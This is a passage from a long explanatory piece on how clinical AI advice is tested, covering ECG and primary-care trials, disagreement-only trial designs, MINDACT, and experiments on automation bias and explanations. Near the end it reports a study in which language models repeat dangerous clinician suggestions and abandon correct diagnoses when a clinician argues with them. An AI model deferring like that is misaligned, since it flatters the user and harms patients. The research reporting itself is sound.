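A later trial at one of the hospitals, Tri-Service General in Taipei, tested a different ECG model. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, looked for patients whose hearts pump too little blood with each beat. An ultrasound scan of the heart can confirm this, so doctors can check the model's surprising flags. In earlier testing, the model had a sensitivity of 72.4% and a specificity of 89.1%.

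The team randomised 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not heart specialists. The model helped doctors find more disease. Within 30 days, they had newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of the AI group and 1.1% of the control group. There was no sign that the model helped patients live longer, as 4.3% of the AI group and 4.5% of the control group died (adjusted hazard ratio 1.00, interval 0.84 to 1.17).

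Thirty days may be too short for treatment of a weak heart to show a benefit, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference in diagnoses rather than deaths, so the model could still have a small effect on mortality. But a hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy, or by the extra diagnoses, could easily have assumed that the model was saving lives.

Doctors also left most of the flags unchecked. Only 231 of the 629 patients flagged in the AI group had an ultrasound scan, and 79 of those scanned had weak hearts. In the control group, 583 patients would have triggered an alert, and 248 of them had a scan for other reasons, which found 50 cases. Doctors with the alert scanned a slightly smaller share of these patients but found more disease, perhaps because the alert helped them decide whom to scan. Nobody knows how many of the 398 unscanned patients in the AI group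 had weak hearts.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult, use an assistant called AI Consult. It sends the officer's notes to a language model and shows a green signal if the model finds no problem, yellow if it finds a minor one, and red if the diagnosis or treatment may be seriously wrong. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a baby with a fever whose officer suspected a cold. A yellow signal came with a recommendation to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later diagnosed a heart defect.

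The first large study of AI Consult covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, according to OpenAI, which supplied the language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that officers who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. The study took place during an active effort to encourage officers to use the tool.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better when clinical officers had the assistant. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers who did not know which officers had the assistant telephoned patients after three days and again after 14. Family physicians, who also did not know, judged whether treatment had failed,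 for example because the patient had to return with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI, but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, so the trial did not demonstrate a benefit. NPR reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the AI. The adjustment matters because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic tended to do worse whoever treated them, the unadjusted comparison would be biased against the AI.

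The trial could have missed a useful reduction in treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from an assistant in clinics where most patients recover anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. In a sample of 2,000 visits, however, the physicians rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate.

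The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. These are close to disagreement cases, because an officer had already written something that the model flagged as wrong or harmful. The physicians rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified in 716 cases.

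The model therefore seems to have been good at detecting problems in the officers' plans, though advice can be safe and appropriate without being better than the officer's plan. The result is also weak evidence about novel advice. The physicians readily recognised most of the recommendations as sensible, so a competent doctor would probably have made many of them. As at Cedars-Sinai, the software mostly caught oversights.

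The trial used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and Agweyu and colleagues regard their results as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate. A newer model might give better advice, but officers could still ignore it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of another kind of assistant, a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist.

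### What the overall result leaves out

All of these trials tested a model together with the people using it. When such a trial finds no benefit, the advice may have been bad, doctors may have ignored good advice, or patients may have done just as well without it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs this combined result because its own doctors may ignore advice too. But the combined result is a poor guide for a doctor deciding whether to follow a particular recommendation.

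An analysis of only the patients whose doctors used the tool is no longer really randomised evidence. StatsChat (2026) makes this point about a trial of an AI stethoscope, which doctors used less and less over time. When the researchers compared patients examined with the stethoscope to apparently similar control patients, it seemed to more than triple the detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The trial had randomised which doctors had the stethoscope, but those doctors chose which patients to use it on, and they may have picked the ones they were already worried about.

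*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial in English general practices that had the same difficulty. A model identified people at high risk of an irregular heartbeat, and researchers invited those in the intervention group for testing. Doctors diagnosed a rhythm problem in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the intervention group and 4.93% of those in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who had the test, the figure was 9.41%. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who don't, so comparing 9.41% with 4.93% probably exaggerates the benefit.

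The comparison of high-risk patients in Lin and colleagues' trial does not have this weakness, because the network flagged patients in both groups the same way and nobody's reaction to the alert affected who was included.

The overall result also averages over all of the model's advice, which can hide harm from the novel part. The Taiwanese mortality trial shows how averaging dilutes an effect. About 10% of patients had a high-risk tracing, so seven fewer deaths per 100 of them became 0.7 fewer per 100 patients overall, the difference between 4.3% and 3.6%. A trial can also find nothing because the model rarely changes what doctors do.

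### Randomising only the disagreements

A more direct design randomises only the patients about whom the model and the doctor disagree. The doctor first records her decision without seeing the model's output. If her decision matches the model's recommendation, the patient receives usual care. If they differ, the patient is randomly assigned to receive either the treatment the doctor chose or the one the model recommended.

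Suppose a share $d$ of cases are disagreements, and following the model in those cases changes the outcome by $e$ on average. In all other cases, the patient receives the same treatment with or without the model, so the effect is zero. A trial that randomises all patients will therefore see an average effect of

$$\Delta = d\times e+(1-d)\times 0 = de$$

The number of patients needed in each group to detect a difference $\Delta$ is approximately

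$$n=\frac{2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome, and the two $z$ values depend on the risks of a false result that the researchers will accept. Because the difference appears squared in the denominator, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many patients. A trial of disagreements looks for $e$ and a trial of all patients looks for $de$, so if the variance is the same in both,

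$$\frac{n_{\text{all}}}{n_{\text{disagreements}}}=\left(\frac{e}{de}\right)^2=\frac{1}{d^2}$$

If disagreements occur in 5% of cases, a trial of all patients has to randomise 400 times as many people as a trial of disagreements alone. But the disagreement trial has to run the model on about 20 patients to find each one it can randomise, so the trial of all patients screens only 20 times as many.

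The assumption of equal variance can greatly affect the number of patients needed. Suppose that following the model in disagreements lowers the risk of death from 30% to 20%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this needs about 580 disagreement cases. If outcomes vary as much among all patients as among disagreement cases, a trial of everyone needs 232,000 patients. But if the patients about whom doctor and model agree are much less ill, with a 5% risk of death, outcomes vary less overall and about 71,000 patients are enough.

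| | Disagreements only | All patients, equal variance | All patients, the rest at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 11,600 | 232,000 | 71,000 |
| Patients randomised | 580 | 232,000 | 71,000 |
| Disagreement patients treated as the model recommends | 290 | 5,800 | 1,770 |

The last row gives an ethical reason to prefer a trial of disagreements. If the model's advice is harmful and raises the risk from 20% to 30% instead, the numbers are the same. A trial of disagreements would then expose 290 patients to bad advice before the harm was detected, compared with 1,770 or more in a trial of everyone.

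A trial of all patients loses more power when doctors ignore the model's advice. If they follow the model in only a share $f$ of disagreements, chosen more or less at random, the average effect falls to $fde$ and the trial needs $1/f^2$ times as many patients. Clinical officers in Kenya fully followed 19.5% of the red alerts. At that rate, if partly following the advice did no good, a trial would need about 26 times as many patients as one in which officers always followed it. A disagreement trial can avoid much of this loss by assigning the treatment itself instead of showing the doctor advice.

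The design reduces the required sample size most when disagreements are rare. At a disagreement rate $d$ of 0.56, roughly that of the OVISS vasopressin rule, a trial of all patients needs only about three times as many people as a trial of disagreements.

A disagreement trial also cannot show whether using the model saves time, or whether doctors grow careless once they rely on it. It misses mistakes that the doctor and the model share, because it randomises only the patients on whom they disagree. A hospital may therefore need both kinds of trial before it decides to use a model.

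### MINDACT as the model case

The best example of the design tested a gene signature, not an AI system. Many women with early breast cancer have chemotherapy after surgery to reduce the risk that the cancer will spread to other organs. Doctors usually estimated that risk from features such as the size and grade of the tumour. The 70-gene signature, sold as MammaPrint, estimates it from the activity of those genes in the tumour. As with an opaque model, its estimate can contradict the usual assessment and comes without reasons that a doctor could check against the patient's case.

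The MINDACT trial enrolled 6,693 women in nine European countries and estimated each woman's risk in both ways. Women were offered chemotherapy if both estimates were high and not if both were low. If the estimates disagreed, the woman was randomly assigned to have one of them guide the decision. Fatima Cardoso and colleagues published the main results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016.

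For 1,550 women (23%), clinical risk was high but genetic risk was low, so the signature's advice was to omit chemotherapy, which most doctors would have recommended. Of those who had no chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive after five years with no spread of the cancer to distant organs. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 92.5%, above the 92% minimum the team had set in advance. Another 592 women (9%) had a low clinical risk and a high genetic risk, and the trial found no clear benefit from the chemotherapy that the signature recommended for them. The trial therefore supported the signature's unexpected advice to omit chemotherapy better than its unexpected advice to add it, a difference that an overall comparison would have hidden.

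The first result is compatible with a small benefit from chemotherapy. Women with high clinical and low genetic risk did about 1.5 percentage points better if they were assigned to it, though the gap could have been due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take more than 6,000 women with this kind of disagreement, about four times as many as MINDACT had. A trial that randomised everyone, instead of only the women with disagreements, would need roughly 19 times as many again, assuming equal variance.

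Martine Piccart and colleagues reported longer follow-up in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2021. The table shows the share of women with high clinical and low genetic risk who were alive without distant spread after eight years.

| | With chemotherapy | Without chemotherapy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0% | 89.4% | 2.6 points |
| Aged 50 or under | 93.6% | 88.6% | 5.0 points |
| Over 50 | 90.2% | 90.0% | 0.2 points |

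For women over 50, following the signature and omitting chemotherapy seems to do little or no harm. Younger women may lose a real benefit, possibly because chemotherapy can suppress the ovaries and so reduce the oestrogen available to the cancer. The analysis by age was exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, even a trial confined to disagreements can average over patients for whom the unexpected advice is good and patients for whom it is not. The advice also looked somewhat safer after five years of follow-up than after eight.

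In MINDACT, the clinical estimate came from a computer program that applied the same formula to every woman, so it was easy to record and the signature could not influence it. A trial of an AI model would instead rely on doctors' judgements, which vary and may change if the doctors know that the model is running. The trial would therefore have to make doctors commit to a decision before they see the model's recommendation.

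### When it is ethical to let chance decide

Researchers can ethically randomise patients between two treatments when experts are uncertain which is better. In MINDACT, treating early breast cancer with or without chemotherapy was acceptable, since both were common. Experts are often uncertain about unusual choices such as early vasopressin too.

A trial may be justified even if the doctor feels certain about the decision they have just recorded, as long as informed experts as a group are uncertain. If the model has done well in earlier studies, those experts may have reason to doubt the doctor's choice. But the patient should know that her own doctor would have chosen one of the two options, and some patients will understandably refuse to take part.

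Researchers also need to keep plainly dangerous advice out of the trial. An independent clinician could review both options before randomisation and exclude the case if either is unacceptable. That clinician is likely to object more often when the advice is more surprising, so the trial may test only mild disagreements. Researchers should report how many cases the reviewer excluded and why.

When a further test can check the model's finding, a trial can randomise which flagged patients get that test. Like hiding alerts in a silent trial, this is fair only until the model's novel flags have proved right often enough to justify testing every flagged patient.

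Unprecedented recommendations need other evidence before a randomised trial, because experts can't be evenly divided over a treatment they know almost nothing about. Researchers would have to proceed as they do with a new drug, starting with a few closely watched patients whose alternatives are poor.

Consent is a further difficulty. In Tsai and colleagues' trial, only the doctors gave consent. The researchers argued that patients faced minimal risk and continued to receive their ordinary care. That argument is reasonable for an alert that a doctor can ignore, but if a trial overrides the doctor's choice of treatment, each patient should decide whether to take part.

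### When to stop

An independent monitoring board usually reviews the results while a trial is under way and can recommend stopping it. Repeated testing raises the risk of a false positive. If two treatments are equally good and the board tests five times as the results accumulate, each time at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding a false difference at least once is about 14%. Boards therefore often require much stronger evidence to stop a trial early. Under one common rule with a single interim review, the p-value halfway through has to be below about 0.005, which means that a difference at least that large would appear less than about 0.5% of the time if the treatments were equally good.

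A trial of novel advice has good reason to require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. In the trial of 580 disagreements, suppose the model's advice raises the risk of death from 20% to 30%. Halfway through, the board would expect about 44 deaths among the 145 patients treated as the model recommended and 29 among the other 145, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.05. That evidence would be far too weak to declare a benefit early, but it could well be enough to suspend a treatment that doctors had advised against. Stopping early for harm will sometimes mean rejecting good advice by mistake, but protecting the patients in the trial requires accepting that risk.

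The Kenyan trial's monitoring board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could suspend or end the trial. The researchers set no formal rule for stopping because of benefit, since the clinical officers remained in charge of every decision. The physicians attributed none of the serious adverse events to the assistant. By the rule of three, zero such events among 4,693 patients puts an upper bound of about 6 in 10,000 on their rate, and allowing for clustering or missed events would raise it. That bound covers all visits, and the bound for visits where the assistant gave its most surprising advice would be much higher.

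### AI trials that come closest

No published trial appears to have randomised treatment only in cases where an opaque AI model and a clinician, judging independently, had disagreed. The nearest is a Swedish trial, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Radiologists had found nothing suspicious on the women's mammograms, but an AI model rated some of them as likely to benefit from a more sensitive scan, and the trial randomly assigned those women to be offered an MRI or not.

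This is close to randomising a model's novel flags, and there are good reasons to do it. About 30% of cancers in women who attend screening are interval cancers, which appear between screenings. In a Dutch trial that selected women by breast density instead, offering an MRI halved the number of interval cancers. However, the Swedish model's flags did not necessarily conflict with the radiologists' readings. A woman can have a normal mammogram and still be at high risk, for example because dense tissue could hide a tumour.

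Boateng and Duong (2026) summarise another recent trial, which used an AI reading of the ECG to look for undiagnosed cirrhosis, a liver disease. Doctors do not normally diagnose liver disease from a heart tracing, so a correct flag in a patient with no other signs would be a novel finding. But the trial randomised groups of patients to a screening strategy, so it tested the strategy as a whole.

Researchers who test a model on all patients can also study its disagreements with doctors. They would need to run the model silently in the control group, as Lin and colleagues did, and have doctors in both groups record a decision before anyone sees the output. They could then compare the disagreement cases between the groups without breaking the randomisation. In the example with a 5% disagreement rate, randomising 11,600 patients would provide the same 580 disagreements as a dedicated trial. The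 comparison would have the same power if doctors in the model's group followed its advice, and the trial would also show what happened to the other patients. The main extra work would be following up 11,020 more patients and persuading busy doctors to record their decisions first.

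## Experiments on how clinicians review unexpected advice

In nearly all of these trials, a clinician decided whether to act on the model's advice. Hospitals rely on that clinician to accept correct novel recommendations and reject wrong ones without seeing the model's reasons. Researchers can measure how well clinicians do this by showing them advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

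### The two errors a reviewer can make

Suppose a model makes 100 novel recommendations, of which 60 are right. A trusting reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. A sceptical reviewer accepts 40% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Trusting reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 54 | 24 |
| Right advice rejected | 6 | 36 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28 | 4 |
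| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 36 |
| Share of accepted advice that is right | 66% | 86% |

The trusting reviewer makes 34 mistakes and the sceptical one makes 40, but those totals treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. With $B$ again standing for the benefit of acting on correct advice and $H$ for the harm of acting on wrong advice, the trusting reviewer's patients gain $54B-28H$ in total, and the sceptical reviewer's gain $24B-4H$. The trusting reviewer therefore does better when

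$$30B>24H,\quad\text{or}\quad H<1.25B$$

A hospital would do better to accept all 100 recommendations than to use either reviewer if $H$ is less than half of $B$, and to reject them all if $H$ is more than six times $B$. If finding a cancer is worth nine unnecessary MRI scans, for example, the hospital should scan everyone the model flags. If the advice is to change a treatment, and a wrong change does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the sceptical reviewer is the better choice.

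The answer also depends on how often the model is right. If only 20 of the 100 recommendations were right, the trusting reviewer would accept 18 right ones and 56 wrong ones, while the sceptical reviewer would accept eight of each. The trusting reviewer would do better only if $H$ were less than about a fifth of $B$. Reviewers therefore can't know how cautious to be unless someone has measured how often the model is right when it disagrees with clinicians.

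### Experiments that planted wrong advice

Most experiments have looked for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence available to the user goes against it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

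| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares their accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions, so the difference combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

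That result is older, and a newer experiment found that experience gave more protection against wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI markings. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers in each group, one or two unusually careful experts could account for the experienced group's result.

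In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment that also measured how clinicians performed without AI help. They gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

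The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Seeing a standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while seeing predictions from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5).

All three of these experiments concerned AI that reads medical images. Language models might be more persuasive because they write fluently, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) examined whether training protects doctors from following wrong advice. The trial, in Pakistan, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could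 consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

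The flawed advice probably did more harm on those three cases than the average suggests. If the whole 14-point difference came from them, the physicians who received it scored about 28 points lower on those cases than the comparison group. But the comparison group received correct advice on the same cases, so part of the gap is the benefit of that advice. The trial shows how much scores depended on the quality of the advice, but not how the physicians would have done with no advice.

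### Safe and unsafe advice in simulated intensive care

Written cases leave out most of what a doctor can check at the bedside. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The task was to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis, as the AI Clinician does, and the team included Matthieu Komorowski, who led the work on that model. But the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control which were safe, so the experiment provides evidence about doctors rather than about the AI Clinician's own advice.

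Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe recommendations and two with unsafe ones. The doctor examined the patient and chose doses for the next hour, then saw the recommendation and chose again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In the 76 encounters with unsafe advice, they would have let about 13 recommendations through. The paper's abstract says 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases where the doctor only asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume the senior doctor would probably have rejected the advice.

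These doctors distinguished good advice from bad much better than either reviewer in the example. At the rates in the experiment, they would accept about 43 of the 60 right recommendations and only seven of the 40 wrong ones. However, the unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated doctors' ability to stop unsafe advice. The researchers had also told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively, which may have made the doctors more careful.

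Doctors who reject advice may still move towards it. The researchers measured this with

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

A doctor who starts at 0.20, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and settles on 0.30 has an influence score of 0.25. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Some doctors who would have stopped a dangerous dose may therefore have shifted their own dose towards it, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

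The nurse was less successful than the screen at changing doctors' minds. In half of the unsafe encounters, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor, and the researchers report that this worked only 5% of the time.

Eye tracking produced the most useful finding for novel advice. The nineteen doctors with working eye-tracking glasses looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but they did not return to the patient's chart or monitor more often after seeing an unsafe one. They seem to have recognised the danger from the dose itself. That works well when the dose is absurd, but a doctor who rejects a dose because it looks wrong, without checking the patient again, will also reject a correct dose that looks wrong.

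In a newer experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested recommendations from a working model on harder decisions. They first evaluated the model on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis and estimated that its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then asked 228 American critical care physicians to make six complex decisions with its help.

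Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the advice would have meant choosing it in 31.8%. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment in only 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite recommendation, even a poor one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. The comparison between 56.3% and 31.8% doesn't establish that physicians did better with the advice than they would have done alone, and it depends on the researchers' judgement of which treatment was best. Even so, it is good evidence that specialists do not simply copy weak advice.

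In all of these experiments, the wrong advice contradicted evidence that a competent clinician could see, and the right advice was what experts would have given. A doctor who rejected everything surprising would therefore have done very well. Researchers could also test clinicians on cases in which a model disagreed with experts and was later proved right. For example, they could take the German mammograms on which radiologists rejected an alert, wait to learn which women developed cancer, and show new radiologists the correct alerts mixed with false alarms.

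### Measured effects of explanations

Explanations should help reviewers most when the model is wrong for a reason they can recognise. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing half of their participants heat maps with the model's predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

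Participants who saw a biased model's predictions with explanations still did 9.1 points worse than they did without AI, compared with 11.3 points worse for those who saw only the predictions. The difference was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The best estimate is that explanations undid about a fifth of the harm, but they might have undone more than half of it or made it slightly worse.

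Explanations for good models have also added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but the further increase was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that doctors don't use explanations to investigate advice they doubt. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked during the intensive care simulation. The screen showed four explanations beside each recommendation, including the measurements that had influenced it most and the predicted effect on mortality. Doctors fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios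 and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. They rated the explanations as fairly useful (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but these ratings did not match how much they had looked at the explanations. The sample was too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations in unsafe scenarios.

Hospitals that ask doctors whether they like an explanation may therefore learn little about whether it improves their decisions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate display, in which clinicians could trace a patient's risk over time and look up the measurements behind it. The 16 clinicians felt more confident with the display but were about as accurate as without it. Extra confidence could be harmful when the model is wrong. However,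 senior clinicians used the display to challenge the model, as reviewers of novel advice should. A larger study might show that this improves their decisions.

### Rejecting advice that is right

Reviewers can also trust a model too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues found in 2024 that doctors did not diagnose written cases significantly better with GPT-4 than with their usual resources. The median score was 74% for doctors using their usual resources and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Doctors with access to GPT-4 also scored lower than GPT-4 alone, perhaps because they lacked practice in asking it questions or did not believe its answers.

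*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a follow-up by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested a redesigned system that compared its own diagnoses with the doctor's and criticised both. Seventy American clinicians used it on the same set of cases. They averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they consulted the AI after forming their own opinion and 85% if they saw its analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly more than the assisted doctors. The gap between the AI and the assisted doctors was narrower than in the earlier trial, although the AI scored about the same, so some of the earlier under-use probably came from how doctors had to use the system. The doctors in the later trial also had more experience with language models.

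The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues examined under-use in more detail in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They gave 180 radiologists chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Confident predictions improved diagnoses, while uncertain ones made them less accurate.

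Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image.

Underweighting a model's advice can make a doctor dismiss a correct finding. Suppose a radiologist's own reading suggests a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then flags the patient. Among patients whose scans look the same to a radiologist, it flags those with the disease six times as often as those without it. The flag should therefore raise the odds to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. A radiologist who gives the flag half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, and arrives at 38%, so she judges the disease unlikely when it is more likely than not.

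If a radiologist treats the model's prediction as independent of her own reading when the same harmless shadow influenced both, she may count the shadow twice and become too sure that the patient is ill. Double counting makes agreement with the model look more convincing than it is, while underweighting the prediction does the most harm when the two disagree.

The AI in that experiment is now old, but clinicians still under-use AI advice in newer studies. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers often ignored red alerts that physicians considered sound. Radiologists, and doctors using language models, evidently accept bad advice in some studies and neglect good advice in others. General encouragement to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

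### When the clinician's opinion changes the advice

Language models create a further difficulty because the reviewer can influence the advice under review. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases. Each model analysed a case alone, then again after reading a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, this time with instructions to do its own analysis. The researchers scripted most of these lists.

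The models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list contained it, though some models may only have been repeating it. When the list left it out, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o but did not fall for one version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Doctors had graded the misleading next steps by the harm they could do. On average, 41.0% of the steps that could cause severe harm and 32.1% of those that could cause death appeared in at least one of 20 attempts by a model. Keeping only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of its attempts reduced these figures to 9.7% and 5.3%. The same filter kept about 73% of the helpful steps that expert clinicians had suggested.

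Lopez and colleagues then had the simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis in 100% of cases when the clinician was right and 97% when the clinician was wrong. GPT-5 with extra reasoning time switched in only about 27% of cases when the clinician was right and no more than about 7% when the clinician was wrong. A model that switches so easily is useless as a check on the doctor, but one that rarely switches will repeat its own mistakes even when the doctor is right. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

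Everett and colleagues found signs of the same effect with real clinicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 3% of cases when it had not seen the clinician's answer and in 48% when it had. A doctor who tells a model what she thinks learns little from its agreement. She may also never see a correct novel diagnosis that the model would have suggested if she had not given her opinion first.

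In tests on three models, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost to misleading input without losing the benefit of expert input. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. A safer arrangement is to record the model's answer before showing it the clinician's.

### Comparing review procedures

How a hospital chooses to organise review may matter as much as who does it. Asking doctors to judge a case before they see the advice is the simplest safeguard against automation bias. Everett and colleagues cite earlier radiology research in which image readers shifted their judgements towards the AI's answer when they saw it first.

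Their own trial found no clear difference in overall score between the two orders (3.0 points in favour of seeing the AI first, interval −1.7 to 7.6). Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI was better than the doctors, so doctors who were easily influenced by it would have done well. In the group that judged first, the AI also received the doctor's opinion, which may have made its advice less useful. The result is therefore weak support for showing doctors the advice first when it may be wrong.

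Clinicians who judged a case before seeing the AI's answer took only about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. After they saw the answer, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Judging first also produces the independent opinions needed for silent trials and trials of disagreements.

A second human reader can catch errors that the first missed. In the intensive care simulation, junior doctors wanted a second opinion in 70% of encounters and senior doctors in 28%. If every senior opinion had led to rejection, the share of unsafe advice that reached the patient would have fallen from 17% to 8%. However, the experiment did not include the senior doctors who would have given these opinions, and a second doctor helps less with findings that doctors in general cannot see.

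Software can also provide the second reading. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

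This is encouraging for ordinary errors, particularly those that one model makes and others do not, but less so for novel advice. The researchers had inserted the mistakes, so the other models had a good chance of detecting them. Models trained on similar texts may share a real mistake and show a green light, or show a red light for a correct diagnosis that contradicts those texts.

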